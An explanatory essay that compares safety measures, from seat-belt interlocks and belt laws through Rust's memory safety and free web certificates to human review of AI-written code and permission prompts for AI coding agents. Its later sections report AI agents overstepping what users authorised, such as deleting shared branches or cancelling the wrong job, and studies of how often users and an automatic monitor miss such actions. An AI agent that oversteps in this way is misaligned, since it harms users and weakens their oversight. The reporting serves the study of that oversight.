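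In the early 1970s General Motors asked four of its engineers to judge how many of the victims of 706 fatal crashes would have been saved by belts and by airbags. They estimated that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 per cent if everybody had worn them, lap belts alone 17 per cent and airbags alone 18 per cent. The company's leaders saw no clear advantage in the airbag. But Westefeld and Phillips report that in cars built before 1972 only about a fifth of occupants wore lap belts and a twentieth wore shoulder belts. At those rates, belts would have saved about 4 per cent of the victims (0.05 × 31 + 0.15 × 17), less than a quarter of the airbag's share. The insurer Allstate criticised the engineers' sample as biased towards severe crashes, so the estimates are rough, but the gap between 4 and 18 per cent leaves a wide margin for error.

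Airbags require no action from users, but they later needed help from a behavioural intervention. In the 1990s passenger airbags killed some children as they inflated, and in 1996 safety agencies, carmakers and insurers responded with a campaign to get parents to put children in the back seat and to get more people to wear belts. Engineers also developed less dangerous airbags, but until those were in cars, protecting children from airbags depended on parents knowing where a child should sit.

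### Laws and policing

In 1970 the Australian state of Victoria passed the first law requiring people to wear seat belts. Albaum reports that use there rose to 75 per cent in the cities and 64 per cent in the countryside, and that deaths of car occupants fell by 24 and 13 per cent respectively in the first nine months. American legislators noticed, and at least twelve states considered similar bills in 1972, but none passed one.

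In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the US transportation secretary, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection, but said the government might drop the requirement if states containing two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers wanted to avoid the cost of airbags, so they founded a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, to persuade states to pass the laws. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and 31 states had passed laws by 1987. Three years of education and outreach had raised national belt use only from 11 to 14 per cent, but it reached 42 per cent in 1987. The campaign still failed to get the requirement dropped, because many of the new laws were too weak to count towards Dole's target, and Americans got both belt laws and airbags.

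Many states chose a weak form of seat belt law, secondary enforcement, under which police may fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Under primary enforcement, police may stop a car for the missing belt alone. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) followed all the states from 1983 to 1997 and estimated that a secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that primary laws cut deaths among car occupants by 5 to 9 per cent, while the estimated effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the statistical method.

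| Year | Belt use in states with primary laws | Belt use in states with secondary laws or none |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 80% | 69% |
| 2014 | 90% | 79% |
| 2025 | 91.9% | 88.7% |

The gap in seat-belt use between states with primary laws and those with weaker laws was 11 percentage points in both 2002 and 2014, and had shrunk to about 3 by 2025. The three rows do not compare the same states, because the number with primary laws rose from 17 in 2002 to 35 in 2025. NHTSA also redesigned its survey in 2024, and the margins of error for the two 2025 figures overlap. Still, the difference looks larger among people without belts, who are most at risk. In 2025 the states with weaker laws had about 40 per cent more unbelted people for the same amount of traffic (11.3 against 8.1 per cent), down from about 55 per cent more in 2002.

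Like the chlorine tablets in Dhaka, seat-belt laws worked best while somebody was visibly paying attention. Belt use often fell within a year of a new law. In Elmira, New York, a well-publicised police campaign raised belt use from 49 to 77 per cent. North Carolina ran the first statewide "Click It or Ticket" campaign in 1993, and use rose from 64 to 80 per cent after three weeks of enforcement. Kidd reports that states need such campaigns to sustain high use, and that larger fines help too. Raising the fine from $25 to $100 was associated with an increase of 6 to 7 percentage points.

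### Why the laws survived and the interlock did not

Americans did not like belt laws much better than the interlock. In a 1978 survey they preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over any policy that forced people to buckle up, whether by a device or by a fine. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) recounts that a Michigan legislator who proposed a belt law in the early 1980s received letters comparing him to Hitler. At least eight states rejected such laws on ideological grounds. Four others passed one, repealed it and later brought it back. Massachusetts did not bring its law back until February 1994, when legislators overrode the governor's veto, according to Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law*.

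One difference is that the interlock affected every owner at every start, even someone moving the car a few yards up a drive. When it failed, it also inconvenienced people who had buckled up. A driver who breaks a belt law usually gets away with it, especially in a state with secondary enforcement. Legislators could therefore win votes by weakening the law, but an interlock could not be weakened in the same way because a car either starts or does not. More people died because of the compromise, but it left belt laws in place, and 21 states strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2019.

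The carmakers' interests mattered as well. General Motors and Ford called for an end to the interlock, and their dealers complained that it hurt sales. Dole's rule gave the same companies a strong financial reason to campaign for belt laws. The timing suggests that this was decisive, since no state passed a belt law during the 1970s, even though Congress for a time offered extra highway money to states that did. Belt laws were probably also harder to defeat because opponents had to fight them in one state capital after another while belt use kept rising. Opponents of the interlock needed to win only in Congress, and they did so about fourteen months after the rule took effect. As more people got used to wearing a belt, the laws required less change from them, and fewer voters had a reason to complain.

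### Do protected drivers take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman challenged car safety regulation as a whole. A driver who speeds arrives sooner but is more likely to crash. He argued that if belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns make crashes less deadly, drivers have less reason not to speed and will do it more. Some of the extra crashes will kill pedestrians and cyclists, whom the new equipment does not protect. This is risk compensation, which economists often call the Peltzman effect.

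Peltzman compared road deaths after the new federal standards with the number he expected from earlier trends and economic conditions. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths, because more deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he described the evidence more cautiously as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

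Leon Robertson, who had led the television experiment, pointed out in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) that other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths among car occupants. Economists later reran the analysis. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers offset some of the benefit, but that the engineering gains "appear to swamp" this effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, put better data into Peltzman's own model and found little or no offsetting.

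All these studies relied on trends over time, which many things besides safety rules can change. People are also more likely to buckle up when the roads are bad, so a simple comparison could make it look as if belts cause deaths. Cohen and Einav avoided this by looking only at the changes in belt use that new state laws produced. If belts made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should have risen after a law, but Cohen and Einav found no significant rise.

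Extra deaths among people outside cars are very unlikely to cancel the whole benefit of a law. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. A law that saved 5 per cent of the occupants would save 1,750 lives. To cancel that, deaths among the others would have to rise by 35 per cent, which researchers could hardly miss. They could miss a rise of 5 per cent, or 250 deaths, which would cancel a seventh of the benefit. Anderson and colleagues also found no effect on people outside cars in their main results. These deaths did rise in some of their alternative analyses, mainly for states that moved from secondary to primary enforcement when the analysis gave larger states more weight.

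Some studies support Peltzman. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safer cars did not change the number of driver casualties. Racing drivers are an extreme case, since their job is to turn any spare margin of safety into speed. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found some offsetting, but used data for whole states or countries. They studied individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. The two devices may not provoke the same response, because drivers can feel antilock brakes working on a wet road but don't notice an airbag until they crash.

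The evidence suggests that riskier driving by people wearing seat belts offsets little, if any, of the belts' benefit. Belt laws did save fewer lives than the government predicted. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official figure was 5,536. The gap is probably due more to cautious people complying first and those most often in deadly crashes complying last.

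Risk compensation and getting round a device both make a safety measure less effective than expected, but they need different remedies. The driver who unplugged the seat sensor in 1974 lost the belt's protection and bore most of the consequences. A driver who buckles up and then speeds is still protected but shifts some of the danger onto pedestrians. Engineers can deal with the first problem by making belts more comfortable or sensors harder to fool. Those changes would not stop belted drivers from speeding, which needs a separate control such as lower speed limits. The interlock failed because drivers got round it, so the Peltzman effect is not needed to explain the failure.

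### What each measure costs in freedom

The longest-lasting objection concerns liberty. In *Auto Seat Belts*, the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly accepted the dashboard light as harmless but objected to "the long hand of government" stopping her from starting her own car. She argued that drunk drivers kill other people, whereas people who don't wear seat belts endanger only themselves. She also resented paying $100 for equipment that buyers did not want and would not use. In Michigan, one opponent of the belt law warned that the government would ban smoking next.

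Defenders replied that unbelted people do endanger others. Kidd cites research that people travelling with an unbelted occupant are 40 per cent more likely to be injured or killed. In a frontal crash, an unbelted back-seat passenger raises the risk of death for the belted driver in front by 137 per cent. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* adds that belts save money that health services would otherwise spend on crash victims. The argument about danger to others is strong when a car is full but does not apply to somebody driving alone. For that driver, the case for a law rests on shared medical costs and on paternalism, the view that the state may sometimes make people act for their own good. The British Parliament treated belt laws as a matter of personal conscience and gave its members a free vote, as it did on abortion and the death penalty. *Paternalism in Historical Context* counts ten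 attempts to pass a belt law between 1973 and 1981, before wearing a belt became compulsory in 1983.

A law also gives the police a new reason to stop people. Some American legislators chose secondary enforcement because they feared that officers would use a primary law to harass minorities. Kidd cites several studies in which minorities received a similar or smaller share of tickets after a state switched to primary enforcement. This is reassuring about fines, but ticket counts leave out drivers whom police stop and then let go.

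Automatic protection doesn't require anyone to do anything, but it also takes a choice away from buyers. William Haddon, who ran IIHS in the 1970s, thought governments should require automatic measures wherever they existed and compel people to act only where none existed. Carmakers told Congress that airbags would add $200 to $300 to the price of every car, and the congressman who led the attack on the interlock wanted buyers to "have an option". Inflating airbags killed some children, a risk their families might never have chosen. A default such as Google's leaves people more freedom because they can switch it off, but it works partly because few will.

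More coercion does not always protect more people. Kidd describes an IIHS experiment with drivers who wore belts only some of the time and had recently been fined for it. A reminder that sounded for 100 seconds or longer, but still let them drive unbelted, raised their belt use by about a third. An interlock that held the car to 15 miles an hour until they buckled up did no better, and one that locked the gearshift raised use by 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Drivers got round the interlocks by sitting on the belt or buckling it behind them, much as others had in 1974, and some worried about being unable to drive away in an emergency.

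## Safer tools for software developers

Drivers learned to get round the seat belt interlock within months, but programmers have largely accepted a tool that works in a similar way. The compiler for the Rust programming language, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, rejects code that contains certain dangerous mistakes. Google has used Rust for a growing share of the code in Android, its phone operating system, and the number of security flaws caused by those mistakes has fallen steeply.

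### A mistake in memory

A program keeps the data it is working on in numbered spaces in the computer's memory. Suppose a website's program sets aside eight spaces for a user's name. The ninth space records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and any other number for yes.

| Name the user types | Spaces 1 to 8 | Space 9 |
|---|---|---|
| ANNA | ANNA | 0 |
| ALEXANDRA | ALEXANDR | A |

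Alexandra's name has nine letters, so the last one lands in the ninth space. Computers store letters as numbers, so that space now holds a number that makes the program treat Alexandra as an administrator. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Many overflows only crash the program, and as ilSoftware.it's *Android, falla critica* (2026) explains, an attacker needs further conditions to use one to run their own code. Another common memory error is "use after free", in which a program gives back some memory and later reads from it, although something else may be stored there by then.

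Most operating systems are written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to prevent these errors. A single line that checks the length of the name would have been enough here. Programmers know this, but they have to remember it every time, in code that many people edit over many years. Testing also doesn't reveal a missing check if all the testers have short names.

In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) puts the historical rate of memory flaws in Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million lines. At that rate, a system of five million lines would contain about 5,000 memory flaws, even if programmers got 999 of every 1,000 lines right. According to the Android Open Source Project, memory errors had been the largest source of Android's security flaws since its first release.

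Rust automatically guards against memory errors that programmers would otherwise have to remember to prevent. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler traces every other part of the program that borrows it. If any part could use the data after the owner has given the memory back, the compiler rejects the program before it can run. The compiler cannot always determine in advance how long a name will be, so for overflows it usually adds a length check to the program. Alexandra's name might then stop the program, but it would not make her an administrator. Languages such as Java also prevent these errors, but they rely on extra software that frees unused memory while the program runs. Rust does not need this software, so it suits the parts of an operating system that control the hardware.

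### Android's record

Google (2024) reported that memory errors accounted for 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, and Vander Stoep puts the share below 20 per cent in 2025. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024. Together, the counts and shares imply that all other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114, which accounts for part of the fall in the share. If other flaws had stayed at 70, memory errors would still have made up about a third of the total in 2024. The fall in the share therefore slightly exaggerates the improvement, but the drop in the number of memory flaws is still very large.

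Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. Engineers keep finding and fixing flaws in code that stays in use, so most of the danger lies in new code. Suppose a system has 1,000 hidden flaws, engineers remove a fifth of them each year and programmers add 200 new ones. The total stays at 1,000. If programmers stop adding flaws, it falls to 800 after one year and to about 330 after five. Arghire, writing for SecurityWeek, quotes Google describing the policy as turning off the tap.

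Vander Stoep claims that Rust code has more than a thousand times fewer memory flaws per line than C and C++ code. Google had found one such flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for C and C++. People have had less time to search the Rust code, so the true gap may be smaller. But even if the Rust code contains another 49 flaws, it would still have about a hundred times fewer per line.

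The one known flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that opens image files. Google found it in 2025 and fixed it before any public release. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10. The error was possible because Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which allows some operations that the compiler cannot check. Operating systems need such blocks, for example to control hardware, and about 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in them. Android's memory manager, Scudo, would still have stopped attackers from using the flaw. It places forbidden zones around large pieces of data, so the overflow crashed the program without overwriting anything useful.

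The 4 per cent is about 200,000 lines. At the old C and C++ rate it would contain about 200 memory flaws, so unsafe Rust seems much safer than its name suggests. Vander Stoep thinks this is partly because the compiler still makes most of its checks inside these blocks, and partly because reviewers look at them more closely. Google responded to the near miss partly with new training on writing unsafe code, which asks developers to change their behaviour, but only in a small and clearly marked part of their work.

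### Why programmers accepted it

The 1974 interlock inconvenienced careful drivers and gave them nothing in return, whereas Rust saves its users time later. Rust changes to Android's code needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in code review, in which colleagues check a change before it goes into the product. Google also undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. A programmer loses a few minutes at the start fixing code the compiler rejects, but a mistake that reaches the finished product can take several teams days to undo.

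All these figures come from the team that runs the programme. Outsiders can check the flaw counts against Google's monthly security bulletins, but not the figures on reviews and reversals. Vander Stoep compared only Google's own Android programmers, many of whom write both languages, but Google did not assign changes to languages at random. Programmers may choose Rust for new, self-contained parts, while C++ changes may more often involve old, complicated code. Most of the saving in review time appeared between 2023 and 2024, which he attributes to growing experience, so Rust may not have been faster for programmers still learning it.

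Rust also makes exceptions easier to spot than the interlock did, because a programmer who bypasses Rust's checks has to write "unsafe" in the code, where reviewers can see it.

The switch to Rust also made safety depend on fewer people's decisions. Android's safety had depended on thousands of programmers taking care with every line of C++. With Rust, a few managers choose the language for a new component, and the compiler then enforces most of the rules. In terms of the formula for lost protection, a company still has to achieve uptake, but correct and continued use then follow almost automatically.

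### What the switch leaves undone

Developers still have to learn a memory-safe language such as Rust, and companies have to want to use it. Google publishes a Rust course, but a small firm with experienced C++ programmers would have to pay for months of slower work. The firm would save some time later, but much of the benefit would go to customers who might otherwise be hacked, and they rarely know which language a product uses. In 2024 the White House urged the technology industry to switch to memory-safe languages. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than half of critical open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and reuse, were written in languages without memory safety.

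Old code also remains in use for a long time. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical buffer overflow in an Android component that creates preview images. An attacker could exploit the flaw without the owner touching the phone. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the C++ file containing the flaw has a copyright notice from 2017, though nobody has said when the error was introduced. The fix will not reach the 43.6 per cent of active Android devices that run versions Google no longer supports. Other owners must wait for their phone's manufacturer to release it.

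Google (2024) describes further engineering fixes that protect its older code. It added automatic length checks to the standard C++ library, which take considerable extra computing power, and changed how Chrome handles memory, which blocked 57 per cent of use-after-free flaws in the browser's most privileged parts. Translating old code is becoming easier too. Google used AI to rewrite giflib, an image-processing library, in Rust, though InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that such translations still need human oversight. One reason, according to TecnoAndroid's *Canonical converte il codice C in Rust*, is that the Rust compiler can show that the new code handles memory safely, but not that it calculates the same results as the old code. Engineers therefore feed both versions huge numbers of odd inputs and compare the outputs.

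### Free certificates for websites

Web encryption spread in a similar way. An encrypted connection, marked by "https" at the start of an address, stops anyone between a visitor and a website from reading or altering the traffic. To offer one, a website needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust, confirming that the site controls its address. For most of the web's history, site owners usually had to buy a certificate, prove control of the address, install the files correctly and repeat the process before the certificate expired. Security experts had recommended this for years, but most owners of small sites did not bother.

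Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software can request, install and renew. The software runs on the website's server and proves that it controls the address, for example by publishing a file that Let's Encrypt has specified. The certificates last only 90 days, which makes renewing them by hand tedious and encourages website owners to leave it to the software. About 40 per cent of page views in Firefox were encrypted at the end of 2015, 58 per cent in June 2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020.

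Let's Encrypt was only partly responsible for the spread of encryption, which had begun before it opened. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, started giving its customers free certificates in 2014. That year Google's search engine also began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher, and in 2018 Chrome began labelling all unencrypted sites "not secure". Google's measures gave owners a reason to switch, and free certificates made switching nearly effortless. The figures do not separate the effects of these changes. Most visitors did nothing, because websites and browsers chose the encrypted connection for them. However, encryption does not show that a site is honest, and phishers can get free certificates too.

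### Who checks the code that AI writes

Rust's compiler applies the same rules to code written by an AI model as to code written by a person, but it cannot tell whether a program does what it should. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of professional programmers working with an AI assistant, gives an example. One programmer asked for a feature that lets users edit their profiles. The AI's code accepted whatever user number came with the request, so anybody could have edited anybody else's profile. The code handled memory correctly, and it took a person to notice the missing check.

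Code review matters more when AI writes much of the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Reviewers have to keep up with that output, and a company can merge a change that nobody has read.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). The company reached the goal in the tenth month.

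| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, because the company also had more people writing code. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers had too much to read, but they did not neglect AI's work in particular. Compared with other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month, pull requests written with AI were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more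 comments.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about security, because a missing permission check causes no trouble until somebody exploits it. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it.

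The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 61 per cent received no review. But many of those projects may review little of anything. In projects with pull requests from both AI agents and people, at least one person reviewed 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of those by people. The reviewers' comments differed, however. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2 per cent on people's work. A separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human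 code.

### Checking for security

Even a careful reviewer may not be thinking about security. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional programmers about security, then gave 14 of them a realistic task to do with an AI assistant. At least 12 left security out of their first request to the assistant, and only two noticed a security problem that the task had not mentioned. Years of experience made no clear difference. The group was small and the stakes were low, and one participant said he would not have accepted the same code at work. But the interview had just reminded them all about security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

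Programmers' own reports suggest that about half check AI-written code thoroughly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use AI coding agents. While 52 per cent said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 69 per cent agreed that reading it line by line could not keep pace. Many were less careful about approving the commands an agent wants to run. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96 per cent of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so the true rates of checking are probably lower.

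Projects still accept some code with flaws that an automatic scanner can spot. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at 322 accepted changes by AI agents. The scanner raised at least one security warning in 15 per cent of them, and some had been accepted without any visible security check or discussion. Scanners also raise false alarms, so not all of the warnings pointed to real weaknesses. AI code is not always worse than human code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), 0.9 per cent of agents' pull requests seemed to contain a password or key written directly into the code, compared with 2.2 per cent of people's. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for OpenAI's Codex to 3.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Code, so the choice of tool can matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

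A company that makes coding tools could therefore do for security what Rust did for memory, by building the check into the tool. Models can often recognise flaws in code they wrote. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked AI models to look for problems in 89 pieces of code that the models had written and that had proven security flaws. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. A tool that always ran such a review would not depend on a programmer remembering to ask for it. It would still have missed about a fifth of these flaws, and the test does not show how often the models would raise false alarms about sound code. According to *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), AI reviewers also often block a change without identifying its actual flaw, which leaves the programmer with little idea what to fix.

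Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to keep some human understanding without asking people to read everything. Independent auditors would choose a few important pieces of work at an AI company and ask the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could, and repeated failures would block the team's releases. The proposal still relies on staff changing their behaviour, but they would have a reason to understand all of their work because they would not know which pieces the auditors would choose. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety scheme for the leading AI developers that includes such a rule.

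## Asking users to approve what AI agents do

Code review catches only the mistakes that end up in the code, and AI coding tools now do much more than write code. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. An agent can delete a database or publish a private file while writing good Rust code, and nobody reviewing that code would know.

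Companies that make agents first dealt with this danger by asking users for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to stop before every file change and every command and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. Developers call these requests permission prompts.

### What a prompt expects of the user

A permission prompt protects people only if they read it, work out what the command would do, compare that with what they asked for and refuse when the two don't match. They have to do this every time a prompt appears, often in the middle of other work.

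AI agents sometimes do more than users authorise while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples adapted from the company's own incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on a shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which might have been a colleague's. Someone reading the commands carefully could have stopped both, but only if they knew whether the shared copies mattered and whose job it was.

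Approval prompts often give users little help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent permission systems, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (a few reports involved both).

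### How people answer

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Some of the difference is natural, since people may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The rejections still show that users are willing to refuse when they understand the question and care about the answer.

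Many users no longer saw the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking. Anthropic counts 5 per cent with a rule that allows any command and another 43 per cent with rules broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Like buckling a seat belt behind the seat, these settings bypass a safety measure. The share of users who had written a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

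People who use agents describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they had become less careful over time and 21 per cent that they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

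Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues' survey also found that 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Among less careful reviewers it was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Awareness probably does not cause carelessness, but it clearly did not prevent it. Similarly, most Americans in 1985 believed in seat belts but did not wear them.

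### The planted command

Approval rates cannot show how many dangerous commands users approve, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not have run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

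Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automatic check, in which a second AI model judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, so readers can work out how many were stopped by both and how many by neither.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
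| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that used both the automatic check and the testers, and stopped a command if either objected, would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands. That raises the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but it requires asking a person about every command. The testers did particularly badly on the 116 commands that the automatic check let through. They refused 6 of them, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the automatic check.

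Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests after seeing too many of them, and it fits research on repeated warnings in hospitals. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

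Fatigue also explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or more breaks would at best have brought them back to rejecting 17 per cent. The rest of the problem must have other causes, perhaps prompts that people cannot easily understand or a belief that the agent would not propose anything harmful.

Anthropic sells the product and presents the automatic check partly as a way to let Claude work for hours without interruption, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. It also chose the commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that affected her own company's customer records. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The gap is wide enough to remain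 after a large correction for these biases. If real developers caught four times as large a share of the commands as the testers did, that would still be only 54 per cent.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that an automatic check is better than constant clicking. But he notes that the check still missed 11 per cent, and he would like more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

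Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose the automatic check may have been doing different work. The flagging could also distort the comparison, because if one mode led to more flags on harmless sessions, its share of harmful ones would be smaller even if the number of harmful actions were the same.

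### The automatic check's own mistakes

The check has two stages. A fast filter, set to err on the side of blocking, allows or blocks each action it reviews. A slower stage then reasons about the blocked actions to release the harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent, and both together blocked 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a developer whose agent takes 250 actions a day would get about one false alarm a day.

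The second stage also releases some dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent went too far, and the full check let through about nine of them (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example by treating a general request to tidy something up as permission for a drastic step the user had not mentioned. In March Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

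An independent test gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made clear what the user wanted but not how far the agent was allowed to go to achieve it. The April version of the check missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's figure, because their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and most everyday ones are not.

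The check therefore seems good at stopping plainly dangerous commands but poor at judging borderline ones. Anthropic's testers faced only plainly dangerous commands, so their failure doesn't show how well people would judge borderline ones. A user knows things that aren't in the conversation, such as who owned the job on the shared computers, and might judge borderline commands better than the check does if she stopped to think.

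### Where people caught more

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a day, including booking a ride to the airport and answering email. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant.

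| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| An automatic check passes safe actions and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action stopped 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words, including any amount of money or recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third were worth refusing, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single bad command among many good ones. Yan's study also counted approving an unrequested lounge pass as a failure, though the pass is only a nuisance and some participants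 may have approved it because they liked the idea.

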